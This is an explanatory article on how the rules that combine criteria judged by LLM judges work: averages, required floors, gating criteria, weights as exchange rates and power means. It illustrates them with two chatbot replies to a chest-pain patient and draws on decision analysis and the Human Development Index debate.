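# Averaging or requiring every criterion: how automated evaluation of AI outputs combines judged criteria

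## What does it mean to combine judged criteria into one verdict?

Developers often have to grade AI outputs that no program can check against an answer key, such as a reply to a patient or a summary of research. They now mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output. The judge works from a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, often with a weight on each. A criterion is one requirement, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance". The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, either met/not met or a number. An aggregation rule then combines the verdicts into one score or one pass decision. This rule is usually a single line of arithmetic, and changing it can change which outputs pass.

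*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that follows these steps. By default, it sends the judge each criterion in a separate call so that a good impression on one does not influence the verdict on the next. Some evaluators instead give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single overall score. The judge then combines the criteria itself, and nobody can directly see the rule it used.

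Evaluators want one result because they have to act on it. A developer with two versions of a model must pick one, and a hospital must either deploy a chatbot or not. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with a higher reward become more likely, requires a single number for each output. That number comes from a reward model, which in the older design is a separate network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of outputs. A judge with a rubric can replace that network, with an aggregation rule combining the judge's verdicts into a rubric reward. The same rule can therefore determine both how a finished system scores and what a new one learns to do.

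### Two replies to one patient

Suppose a patient describes crushing chest pain and asks a chatbot what might be causing it. A judge scores two replies from 0 to 1 on accuracy, completeness (whether the reply answers what the patient asked), clarity, tone and emergency referral. Reply A is correct, thorough, clear and kind, but never tells the patient to get emergency help. It scores 1 on the first four criteria and 0 on emergency referral. Reply B is middling throughout. It tells the patient to go to hospital, though it could have done so sooner, and scores 0.7 on all five criteria.

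The mean is 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B. With a pass mark of 0.75 on the mean, A passes and B fails. If the rule instead requires at least 0.6 on every criterion, A fails and B passes on the same scores from the judge.

In the rules, x₁ to xₘ are the verdicts on m criteria, w is a criterion's weight, f is its floor and c is the pass mark on the average. The results below use equal weights, a floor of 0.6 and a pass mark of 0.75. The mixed rule in the last row applies a floor only to emergency referral.

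| Rule | An output passes if | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | (w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ) ≥ c | pass | fail |
| Conjunctive | xᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every criterion i | fail | pass |
| Disjunctive | xᵢ ≥ fᵢ for at least one criterion i | pass | pass |
| Mixed | xᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every required criterion i, and the weighted average ≥ c | fail | fail |

Under a compensatory rule, a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. Reply A's four perfect scores make up for the missing referral, which is how an average can hide a severe failure. Adding penalties does not by itself change this. The scoring formula in *Autorubric* allows negative weights: it subtracts the penalties, divides by the total positive weight and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the missing referral were a penalty of weight 1 against four positive criteria of weight 1 each, reply A would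 get (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75, still enough to pass. The framework also lets a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the user decides how that answer affects the score. If the judge gave that answer on A's referral, skipping the criterion would raise A's score to 1.00, while counting it as zero would leave the score at 0.80.

A conjunctive rule passes an output only if it reaches the required level on every criterion. A disjunctive rule passes it if any one criterion is good enough. A disjunctive rule seems strange for grading quality, since an output could pass on a pleasant tone alone, but it is a natural way to flag problems. An evaluator who sends a reply for human review whenever it fails any criterion is applying a disjunctive rule to failures, which is equivalent to a conjunctive rule for passing.

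Mixed rules require some criteria and let the rest compensate for one another. Professional examinations already use them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes credentialing tests in which candidates need both a passing total and sufficient competence on one item or a small set of items. In a rubric, such an item is a gating criterion, and an output that fails it cannot pass, however well it does on the others. In the table, B meets the gating criterion but its average is too low, so lowering the pass mark to 0.65 would pass B and still fail A.

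*Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) defines a rule that accepts an option if it satisfies at least t of m criteria. Setting t = 1 gives the disjunctive rule, and t = m gives the conjunctive one. If a met criterion counts as 1 and an unmet one as 0, the condition is x₁ + … + xₘ ≥ t. So on a yes/no rubric, requiring every criterion is the same as averaging with a pass mark of 100%, and a pass mark low enough to permit a miss allows some compensation. This equivalence does not hold for graded verdicts, because Reply B clears every floor with an average of only 0.70.

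### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary is much older than language models. Kohli and Jedidi trace the conjunctive and disjunctive rules to H. M. Johnson in 1935, through a 1951 work by the psychologist Clyde Coombs. In 1964, Coombs and Robyn Dawes both wrote about such rules as models of how people choose among options and select candidates. In 1970, Hillel Einhorn compared the rules with the linear model, a weighted sum that psychologists then commonly used to describe expert judgment, and reported that the rules fit certain decision data better.

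Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, explains the idea through personnel selection, where employers had long used "multiple cut-offs". For example, a pilot applicant with poor eyesight cannot make up for it with high intelligence. Einhorn's mathematical version, which was smoother than a cut-off, modelled the logarithm of the final judgment as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the separate scores. This amounts to multiplying the scores together, each raised to a power, so one score near zero pulls the result towards zero, however good the others are.

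Einhorn expected people to rely on conjunctive rules when wrongly accepting someone would have serious consequences, but the evidence for this is thin. Ogilvie asked participants in two experiments to predict the job performance of 40 graduate applicants from six numbers about each. The linear model fit their ratings better overall. The conjunctive model fit equally well in the first experiment when the instructions stressed the consequences of a mistake, but this did not happen in the second. In Einhorn's own studies, as Ogilvie recounts them, the conjunctive model fit better when students chose among jobs, and the two models fit equally well when faculty and graduate students judged applicants for graduate school.

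Even when a weighted average fits someone's choices well, that person may really be using cut-offs, because weighted sums approximate most judgments in which more of each quality is better. Kohli and Jedidi found a similar ambiguity in records of 569 breast tumours. A rule that classed a tumour as malignant when at least two of seven cell characteristics indicated cancer fitted the data about as well as an ordinary weighted regression. Yet for a cell sample with low values on two important characteristics and high values on the rest, the regression put the chance of malignancy at 0.16%, while the counting rule put it above one half. The data contained no case that could show which was right, because cancer tends to alter several cell features at once.

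The same thing can happen with AI outputs. When each reply is either good or bad on every criterion, an average and a set of floors will mostly give the same verdicts, and past results will give little reason to prefer either method. The verdicts differ on lopsided outputs like reply A.

Educational testing borrowed the three terms for rules that combine several test scores into a decision about a pupil. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman compare such rules for identifying gifted students and call them "and", "or" and "mean". The field also uses the terms for models of how skills combine within a single test question. *Deterministic Input, Noisy Mixed Modeling for Identifying Coexisting Condensation Rules* (2023) sorts these models into conjunctive ones, where a pupil needs every skill to answer correctly, disjunctive ones, where any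 one skill is enough, and compensatory ones, where mastery of one skill may make up for lack of another.

"Compensatory" more commonly refers to sums and averages, but *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* (2026) calls the disjunctive model "fully compensatory" because one mastered skill makes up for the absence of all the others.

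Decision analysts have to combine criteria when they advise on choices with conflicting aims, such as low cost and safety. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny call this preference aggregation. Each criterion yields a partial preference among the options, and the analyst must combine these into a global preference. They note that this closely resembles the much older problem of combining votes.

### Judges, questions and attempts

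Comparing criteria to voters can mislead in AI evaluation, because evaluators often have several judges as well as several criteria. With N judges and M criteria, *Autorubric* collects N × M verdicts. It first merges the judges' votes on each criterion, by majority, by weighted vote, by unanimity or by accepting any single vote, and then combines the criteria. Requiring judges to be unanimous resembles requiring every criterion to pass, but it addresses uncertainty about whether a single criterion is met. If judges split two to one on whether a reply contains an ambulance referral, at least one of them is wrong. But a reply can pass one criterion and fail another without any judge being wrong, since it can be both kind and dangerous. Adding judges may settle whether the referral is there, but the evaluator still has to decide whether good tone makes up for its absence.

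Benchmarks also average over test questions. ResearcherBench, a test of AI systems that search and summarise the scientific literature, has 65 questions and a total of 931 criteria, weighted from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. Each answer is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets, and the benchmark's main score is the mean of those shares. A benchmark can average over questions in this way however strict its rule for combining criteria within each question.

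Two systems are each judged on 100 tasks, with five criteria per task. The first misses exactly one criterion on every task. The second meets all five on 80 tasks and none on the other 20. Both meet 80% of the individual criteria, a share called the criterion pass rate. The all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a system meets every criterion, is 0% for the first and 80% for the second.

Candidates for professional licences can often retake an examination they have failed, and Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, treat retakes as a special problem for the accuracy of pass decisions. An evaluator can likewise draw several replies from a model to the same prompt and count a success if any one passes, or only if all of them do. Either way, the evaluator must first combine the criteria within each reply. Taking the best verdict on each criterion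 across attempts would combine A's four perfect scores with the referral from another draft, and the evaluator would record a flawless reply even though no patient received one.

### Ranking outputs and accepting one

An evaluator may want to know which of two outputs is better, or whether a given output is good enough. Bouyssou and colleagues include both kinds of answer among the recommendations an analyst can make, as a ranking of the options or a subset of good ones. Mean scores can rank outputs without a pass mark, but one output will rank first even if all of them are dangerous. Deciding whether to accept an output requires a fixed standard. Licensing relies on such a standard rather than on how candidates rank, because its aim, as Margolis and colleagues describe it, is to protect the public by ensuring at least a minimum level of competence.

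Scores can be reliable for ranking systems but unreliable for deciding which ones meet a pass mark. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet-4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, grade three research systems on ResearcherBench. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but their scores differed widely. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet-4.5 and 0.771 with Gemini-3-Flash, and Google's, which came top, scored 0.692 and 0.810. A pass mark of 0.75 would therefore accept both systems under Gemini-3-Flash and neither under Claude Sonnet-4.5. The ranking was also less certain than the judges' agreement suggests, because the gap between the top two systems was statistically significant with only one judge.

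A bare conjunctive rule, by contrast, returns only pass or fail, so it doesn't show which of two failures came closer to passing. In Kohli and Jedidi's two-stage model of consumer choice, which avoids this limitation, the buyer first screens out unacceptable products and then chooses among the rest. With a floor of 0.6, this procedure removes reply A before comparing averages. It is harder to use in training, because a model early in training may produce only drafts that fail the screen, and the reward must still distinguish the better drafts from the worse.

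## Why can an average let a severe failure pass?

Reply A has a higher mean than reply B because it scores 0.3 higher on each of four criteria, or 1.2 in all, and only 0.7 lower on emergency referral. Giving the referral more weight helps, but only up to a limit that can be worked out from the weighted sums.

### Weights are exchange rates

In a weighted average whose weights sum to 1, losing one unit on criterion j lowers the score by wⱼ, and criterion r has to rise by wⱼ/wᵣ to restore it. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, call this amount the substitution rate. For any scoring formula, it is the ratio of the formula's slopes in the two criteria, and for a weighted sum that ratio is constant. Suppose emergency referral has a weight of 0.3 and tone a weight of 0.1. A gain of 0.6 on tone then cancels a drop of 0.2 on referral, whether referral falls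 from 1.0 to 0.8 because the reply mentions the hospital a little late, or from 0.2 to 0 because the reply no longer even hints at it.

People who write rubrics often treat weights as measures of importance, giving the more important criterion the larger number. Munda and Nardo found that makers of composite indicators, which combine several statistics about a country into one index, do the same. They object that importance is a property of the criterion, while an exchange rate depends on the units. In their example, €100 million of GDP makes up for one percentage point of protected species. If the index measures GDP per person instead, €100 a head makes up for that point. The weight on GDP then has to change, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much species matter. Rescaling each country's figure as a fraction of the leader's doesn't remove the problem, because €100 million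 is then 0.001 of the scale for total GDP, while €100 is about 0.003 of the scale for GDP per person.

*Step 6* (2019), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also interprets a weight in an average as how much an advantage on one indicator can offset a disadvantage on another.

A rubric with met/not met verdicts avoids part of the objection, since every criterion goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. A criterion's weight is then the value of meeting it, which is close to what people mean by importance. But the weight still determines how much credit on other criteria makes up for failing this one. Munda and Nardo point out that in a sustainability index that uses weights this way, clean air can compensate for a loss of drinking water.

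They accept only one way of setting such weights, which starts from trade-offs. The analyst shows a decision maker two options that differ on two criteria and adjusts one score until the decision maker is indifferent between them. With N criteria, N − 1 such judgments determine all the weights, since the weights sum to 1. For the chest-pain rubric, a doctor would have to say what improvement on the other criteria would make up for leaving out the referral. If no improvement would, the referral needs more than half of the total weight, and only one criterion in a rubric can have that much.

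In *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, Munda (2002) argues that if people intend weights to show how important each criterion is, the rule that combines the criteria should not let a high score on one fully make up for a low score on another. He was writing about public planning, where weights often express ethical positions.

### How far a heavier weight can go

An output that fails criterion j completely and meets every other criterion perfectly scores 1 − wⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. It passes if that score is at least the pass mark t, so criterion j can block a pass on its own only if wⱼ > 1 − t. At a pass mark of 0.75, the weight must exceed 0.25, and because the weights sum to 1, at most three criteria can have weights that large. In general, fewer than 1/(1 − t) criteria can each block a pass on their own, which means at most one at a pass mark of 0.5, two at 0.6 and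 nine at 0.9.

If three criteria each have a weight above 0.25, they together make up more than 0.75 of the total, so an output that meets all three passes even if it fails everything else. Raising the pass mark instead of the weights lets minor criteria block a pass too. At a pass mark of 0.9, an output that fails any one of five equally weighted criteria fails overall, even if that criterion is tone.

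Reply A passes unless the referral's weight is above 0.25. If the other four criteria share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher than B until the referral's weight reaches 0.30. At a weight of 0.28, both replies fail, but A still ranks first even though it never mentions emergency help.

Long rubrics make it harder for a weighted average to catch a severe failure. On a ResearcherBench question with 14 criteria, which is about the average, a core finding with the top weight of 3 makes up at most 3/16 of the total, or about 0.19, even if every other criterion has a weight of 1. An answer that missed only the core finding would score at least 0.81, so it would pass if the pass mark were 0.75. Each added minor criterion shrinks the core finding's share further, even though its weight stays the same.

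Penalties are an exception because they are not counted among the weights that sum to 1. In *Autorubric*'s formula, a penalty larger than a quarter of the total positive weight prevents an output from passing at a threshold of 0.75, so it works as a gating criterion. A rubric can contain any number of such penalties.

The same weakness affects rankings. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) shows this for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can transcribe nearly every character correctly and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar's "compensatory masking" proposition covers any weighted average of two or more criteria, with positive weights that sum to 1 and scores between 0 and 1. Whatever the weights, there are two possible systems where the first has the higher average but the second scores higher on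 a chosen critical criterion.

We can prove this by constructing such a pair. Let the first system score 0 on criterion j and 1 on every other criterion, so its average is 1 − wⱼ. Let the second score b on every criterion, so its average is b. Since wⱼ is less than 1, we can choose b strictly between 0 and 1 − wⱼ. The first system then has the higher average, although it scores 0 on the critical criterion and the second scores b. Replies A and B are a pair of this kind, with wⱼ = 0.2 and b = 0.7.

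The proposition shows that such pairs are possible but not how often they occur among real systems. It also assumes that someone has decided which criterion is critical. If j were tone, ranking the first system higher could be reasonable. Lonkar therefore advises first deciding which systems are acceptable, by setting a maximum error rate for each critical kind of field, and then using the average only to rank the systems that qualify. Evaluators should set those limits before they look at the test results. The paper reports no experiment, so the advice rests on the argument alone.

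Severity weights do not replace this first step. Suppose an invoice total has a weight of 10 and each of the 40 other fields has a weight of 1. A system that gets only the total wrong scores 40/50, or 0.80. With 90 other fields, the same mistake gives a score of 0.90.

### When is adding justified?

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state that a sum can represent a person's preferences over three or more criteria if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. They cite the economist Gérard Debreu and a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Mutual preferential independence means that trade-offs within any group of criteria stay the same whatever the levels of the other criteria. For this to hold, someone who would give up some completeness for a kinder tone in an accurate reply must be willing to make the same trade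 in an inaccurate one.

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give an everyday example in which the value of one attribute depends on another. Many diners prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no fixed number of points for red wine can represent their taste.

Medical advice can violate the condition in the same way. Clear writing improves a reply that gives the right dose of a drug, but it can make a reply that gives a dangerous dose worse, because the patient is more likely to follow the instruction. Let v(clear) and v(unclear) be the points that a sum awards for clarity. Ranking the accurate replies correctly requires v(clear) > v(unclear), and ranking the dangerous ones correctly requires v(clear) < v(unclear). No choice of points or weights satisfies both.

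According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors blame such cases on badly chosen criteria. On that view, the rubric should replace accuracy and clarity with one criterion, such as whether the patient learns the right dose. This often makes sense, but the rubric's author first has to notice that accuracy and clarity interact.

Scoring each criterion on its own also requires what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, meaning that an improvement on one criterion must be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. They give the example of a person who values life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length in years (and by a term for consumption, held fixed here). These preferences are preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a valid sum. But an analyst who asks about quality and length separately, as analysts usually do, and adds the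 answers gets a different formula that can rank options wrongly. With equal weights on quality and length, that formula ranks zero years in perfect health above one year in poor health, because the zero-year life still gets full marks for quality.

An evaluator whose LLM judge scores every criterion in a separate call is in the same position as that analyst. The judge awards points for a kind tone whether or not the reply sends the patient to hospital. If kindness should count for less in a reply that leaves a heart attack untreated, the sum gives the tone too much credit. Smith and Dyer recommend two checks before adding scores. The first is whether the trade-off between two criteria depends on the other criteria, and the second is whether the value of improving one criterion depends on the others. They observe that analysts often skip the second. One of their examples is a model for the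 US Air Force that added up 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems. Its published account mentions only "standard decision analysis techniques".

### Stated weights and effective weights

Even where adding is justified, the weights in the rubric may be a poor guide to which criteria decide the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third on each. The three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. The variance of the average is then (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. Publications account for 7/9 of it, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the last two, but its own formula gives 1/9.)

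Even when every score has the same variance and weight, correlations between scores can give some criteria more influence than others on the final index. For example, if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to both, the squared correlation with the index is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

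Psychometricians in the late 1960s defined a criterion's effective weight as its share of the variance in the total score, or cov(y, wᵢxᵢ)/var(y), where y is the total, xᵢ is the score on the criterion and wᵢ is its assigned weight. On a yes/no rubric, the score on a criterion met with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if half the outputs meet it and about 0.01 if 99% do. If the two criteria have equal assigned weights and no criteria are correlated, the second has about one twenty-fifth of the effective weight of the first. Severe failures are often this rare, so an average over many outputs mostly reflects more common and milder faults.

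A low effective weight can be appropriate. If every system includes the referral, the referral should not decide which system ranks first. But it is a problem when people assume the stated weights describe what drives the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the criteria's actual influence. In most cases, because of the correlations, no set of non-negative weights could produce the stated importance.

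LLM judges also distort the average. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that score each criterion as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score on replies that truly meet it minus its average score on replies that do not. Under equal weights, meeting a criterion adds its gain divided by the number of criteria to the overall score. How much one criterion counts relative to another therefore depends on how sharply the judge separates good replies from bad ones on each, even though nobody chose that weighting.

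Suppose a judge scores three equally weighted criteria, and meeting them raises their scores by 30, 10 and 10 points. A reply that meets only the first averages 10 points more than one that meets none. A reply that meets only the other two averages 6.7 points more, so it ranks lower despite meeting more criteria. Fan and colleagues observed wide differences between these gains with Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge. On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

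Equalising the gains seems the natural cure, but it made things worse. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale each criterion so that unmet replies averaged 0 and met ones averaged 1. The share of groups of replies that the judge's scores put in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. To explain this, they split the difference in reward between two replies into three parts:

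- a base signal, which depends on how many more criteria the better reply meets
- an imbalance term, which is positive when the better reply meets the criteria with the larger gains
- a residual, which is the remaining variation in the judge's scores

Rescaling removes the imbalance term, but it also divides the residual by the gain, which magnifies the noise on the criteria where the judge separates replies least. The imbalance term can also favour the better reply about as easily as the worse one. The original scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the term favoured the better reply and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

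Their remedy leaves the gains unchanged and clips extreme scores, so that no single criterion can move the total too far. Clipping raised the share of perfectly ordered groups to 77.2%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it raised the share only from 84.9% to 85.4% on the same data, and on a separate test set it did slightly worse than the raw scores, at 81.0% against 81.6%. The benchmark's official importance weights didn't reliably help either. Compared with equal weights, they lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two.

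In all these tests, the right order is determined by the number of criteria met, so the results show how closely a judge's scores match an equal-weight count. Scores that matched the count perfectly would still put reply A, which met four criteria, above a reply that met only the referral criterion and two others.

### What averages do well

Averaging suits criteria that are interchangeable signs of one quality. A rubric for readability, for example, might check for short sentences, familiar words, a logical order and explained abbreviations. A reply with one unexplained abbreviation can still be easy to read, and meeting the other three criteria is good evidence that it is. Requiring all four would reject the reply over a minor flaw. Averaging also lets some of the judge's mistakes cancel out.

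Simple averages also have a strong record in prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes collected five studies in which people predicted an outcome from several numbers. He compared their predictions with an equal-weight sum of the same numbers and with regression, which fits the weights to past cases. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

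| What people predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

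Equal weights beat the human judges every time, and beat regression in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. According to Dawes, this is because fitted weights are unstable without about 15 to 20 cases per predictor, and because moderate changes in the weights barely alter the result. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. A rubric author with little labelled data therefore has good reason to start from equal weights and focus on choosing the criteria.

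The finding holds only if the analyst first puts the predictors on a common scale and a higher value on each predictor points to a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. A reply that states a dangerous dose breaks the second condition, because clearer writing does not point to a better outcome there.

Dawes also had comparative choices in mind, such as filling a fixed number of places with the best applicants. When critics objected that correlations ignore how serious mistakes are, such as turning away a qualified student, he answered that most social choices are comparative and need a good ranking. His best-known example is a choice of this kind. In the 1970s, Denver's police, politicians and civil liberties groups disagreed over which bullet officers should use. Researchers had ballistics experts rate the candidates on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders,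 then summed the ratings with equal weights because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The city adopted the bullet that ranked best, which had more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use.

The city had to choose a bullet, so the best available one was the right choice, but a hospital testing a chatbot can decide not to deploy any. Dawes dismissed his critics partly because they never specified the harm they had in mind, but the hospital can specify the harm of a reply that leaves out the ambulance. It could average the four signs of readability, as Dawes would recommend, and keep the referral out of that average.

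## What rules lie between averaging and requiring every criterion?

Decision analysts have devised several rules that limit how far good scores can make up for a bad one. Some change the formula for the average, while others keep the average and add conditions to it.

### Power means

The power means are a family of averages controlled by a single number, p. With weights that sum to 1, the formula is

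Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + … + wₘxₘᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary weighted average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score on any criterion. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, x₁^w₁ × … × xₘ^wₘ, which decision analysts also call the weighted product.

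Suppose reply A now hints faintly that the patient should see someone, and the judge gives it 0.1 on emergency referral instead of 0. Its other four scores are still 1, and reply B still scores 0.7 on everything, so every power mean gives B 0.70. The last column shows how many equally weighted criteria a rubric needs before a reply with one score of 0.1 and 1 on the rest reaches a pass mark of 0.75.

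| Rule | p | Reply A | Reply B | Criteria needed for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 27 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.70 | never passes |

Reply A ranks first under the arithmetic mean and second under the other three rules. The order flips at about p = 0.28. But a long rubric also dilutes a severe failure under the geometric mean, though more slowly than under the arithmetic mean. On a rubric with 14 equally weighted criteria, the reply with one score of 0.1 would get 0.85.

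The geometric mean also makes the trade-off between criteria depend on their current scores, whereas a weighted average keeps it constant. A small gain on criterion j raises the overall score (wⱼ/xⱼ) / (wᵣ/xᵣ) times as much as the same gain on criterion r, so a gain on a criterion counts for more when its score is lower. For reply A, a small gain on referral raises the overall score ten times as much as the same gain on tone, while for reply B the two gains have the same effect.

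Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply*, describes another difference between adding and multiplying scores, using the example of a manager choosing an assistant on skill and personality. One candidate scores 9 on skill and 1 on personality, and another scores the reverse. Suppose a third, in between, scores 4 on both. No weighted average can rank the third candidate first, because at least one of the other two always averages 5 or more. Multiplying the scores puts the third candidate first, with 16 against 9 for each of the others. In an account Tofallis quotes, a Polish law made organisers of public tenders disclose their weights, and the organisers soon found that they had to pick either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one.

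Tofallis suggests choosing between adding and multiplying by asking how many units of one criterion you would give up for one unit of another, and whether you would accept that rate at both ends of the range. If you would, adding is appropriate. If you would accept a constant rate only when the changes are measured in percentages, multiplying is appropriate. If neither holds, you need another rule.

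Whether scores are multiplied or added often makes little difference. Tofallis multiplied each school's raw scores on four criteria for 83 British business schools and compared the resulting ranking with a published league table that added standardised scores. On average, a school moved by less than one place.

### Zeros and scales

Reply A's original score of 0 on referral makes its geometric mean 0, however small the weight on referral. The evaluator may want that result when a reply omits an ambulance referral, but a 0 on tone would also make the mean 0.

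If every verdict is either 0 or 1, each power mean ranks outputs the same way as either the weighted average or the conjunctive rule, which requires every criterion. For p above 0, the power mean is the weighted share of criteria met, raised to the power 1/p, so it gives the same ranking as the weighted average. For p at or below 0, it is 1 if the output meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, which is the conjunctive rule. A geometric mean (p = 0) is therefore a compromise between the two only when the judge gives graded scores.

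Graded scores need a meaningful zero if they are combined with a geometric mean. Suppose a judge scores two replies on two criteria from 1 to 5, giving the first reply 5 and 1 and the second 2 and 2. The geometric means are 2.24 and 2.00, so the first reply ranks higher. If the evaluator first subtracts 1 from every score so that the scale starts at zero, the scores become 4 and 0 for the first reply and 1 and 1 for the second. The geometric means are now 0 and 1, so the second reply ranks higher. An arithmetic mean would rank the first reply higher on both scales.

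Multiplying all the scores on a criterion by a constant, however, leaves a geometric ranking unchanged. Tofallis gives the example of a panel member who never awards more than 9 out of 10 because 10 would mean perfection. If that member's scores are all nine-tenths of what they would otherwise be, every candidate's product shrinks by the same factor. The strict scores still lower every candidate's overall score, which is a problem if there is a fixed pass mark.

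### The Human Development Index

The best-known public use of the geometric mean is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes for most countries. The index converts life expectancy, schooling and income into three scores from 0 to 1 and combines them with equal weights. It used the arithmetic mean until 2010 and has used the geometric mean since.

In *Measuring Wellbeing*, Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) defended the change. They were the director and the head of statistics of the UNDP office that produces the index, but wrote in their own names. They argued that people can partly make up for a lack in one area of life with another, but only above some basic level, since education is of little use to someone who is starving. Economists measure how far one component can substitute for another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for the minimum,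 1 for the geometric mean and infinite for the arithmetic mean. Klugman and Kovacevic acknowledged that other values would also have been a compromise, but only the geometric mean gives rankings that do not depend on the scale of each component.

They also warned that the lower bounds now mattered more, because a country at the minimum on any component would get an index of zero. The 2010 index set those bounds at 20 years for life expectancy and $163 a year for income per person.

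The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the exchange rates that followed. Let y be income per person and L life expectancy. The HDI uses the logarithm of income, so under the geometric mean the extra income that makes up for one lost year of life is roughly

y × ln(y/yₘᵢₙ) / (L − Lₘᵢₙ)

Under the arithmetic mean with the same bounds, the value of an extra year of life is y × ln(yₘₐₓ/yₘᵢₙ) / (Lₘₐₓ − Lₘᵢₙ). Under the geometric mean, it is that amount multiplied by the ratio of the country's income score to its health score. Switching to the geometric mean therefore lowered the value of a year of life wherever a country scored higher on health than on income, and lowered it almost to zero in a country whose income was close to $163.

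Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, found that the value of longevity in the index had fallen in all but eight of 169 countries. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, an extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person. If a policy there cut life expectancy by a year and raised annual income by $0.52 per person, the index would rise. In the richest country, a year was worth about $9,000, more than 17,000 times as much, although average income was 460 times Zimbabwe's.

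Francisco Rodríguez, the UNDP office's head of research, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do with their lives. It does not measure how much a society values life or money. Extra income expands those capabilities a great deal in a very poor country and hardly at all in a rich one, so he said we should expect very different exchange rates. He also argued that the earlier constant rates were worse, because they implied that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should give improving health no higher priority than before.

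Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw. But he pointed out that substitution is a matter of exchange rates between components, so UNDP could not change the formula to fix those rates and then call the new ones irrelevant. He preferred Satya Chakravarty's index, which also limits substitution. A later article, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates but that the HDI produces more sensible country rankings.

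UNDP kept the geometric mean. The *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as the worked example, with scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Benin's HDI is 0.515, and an arithmetic mean would give 0.525, so the formula makes little difference to a country with fairly even scores. Within education, UNDP still takes the arithmetic mean of adults' past schooling and children's expected schooling. This lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other, which UNDP accepts because many countries where adults had little schooling are now trying to enrol all their children.

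A rubric author can run into Ravallion's problem too, because the geometric mean penalises the lowest score most, whether or not that failing is dangerous. A reply that is perfect except for a tone score of 0.1 gets 0.63, the same as reply A, which only hinted at a referral. If a reply scored 0.2 on referral and 0.02 on tone, a small improvement in tone would count ten times as much as the same improvement in referral. Unequal weights help, but before relying on them, the author should work out how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another when scores are low.

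### Geometric means in AI evaluation

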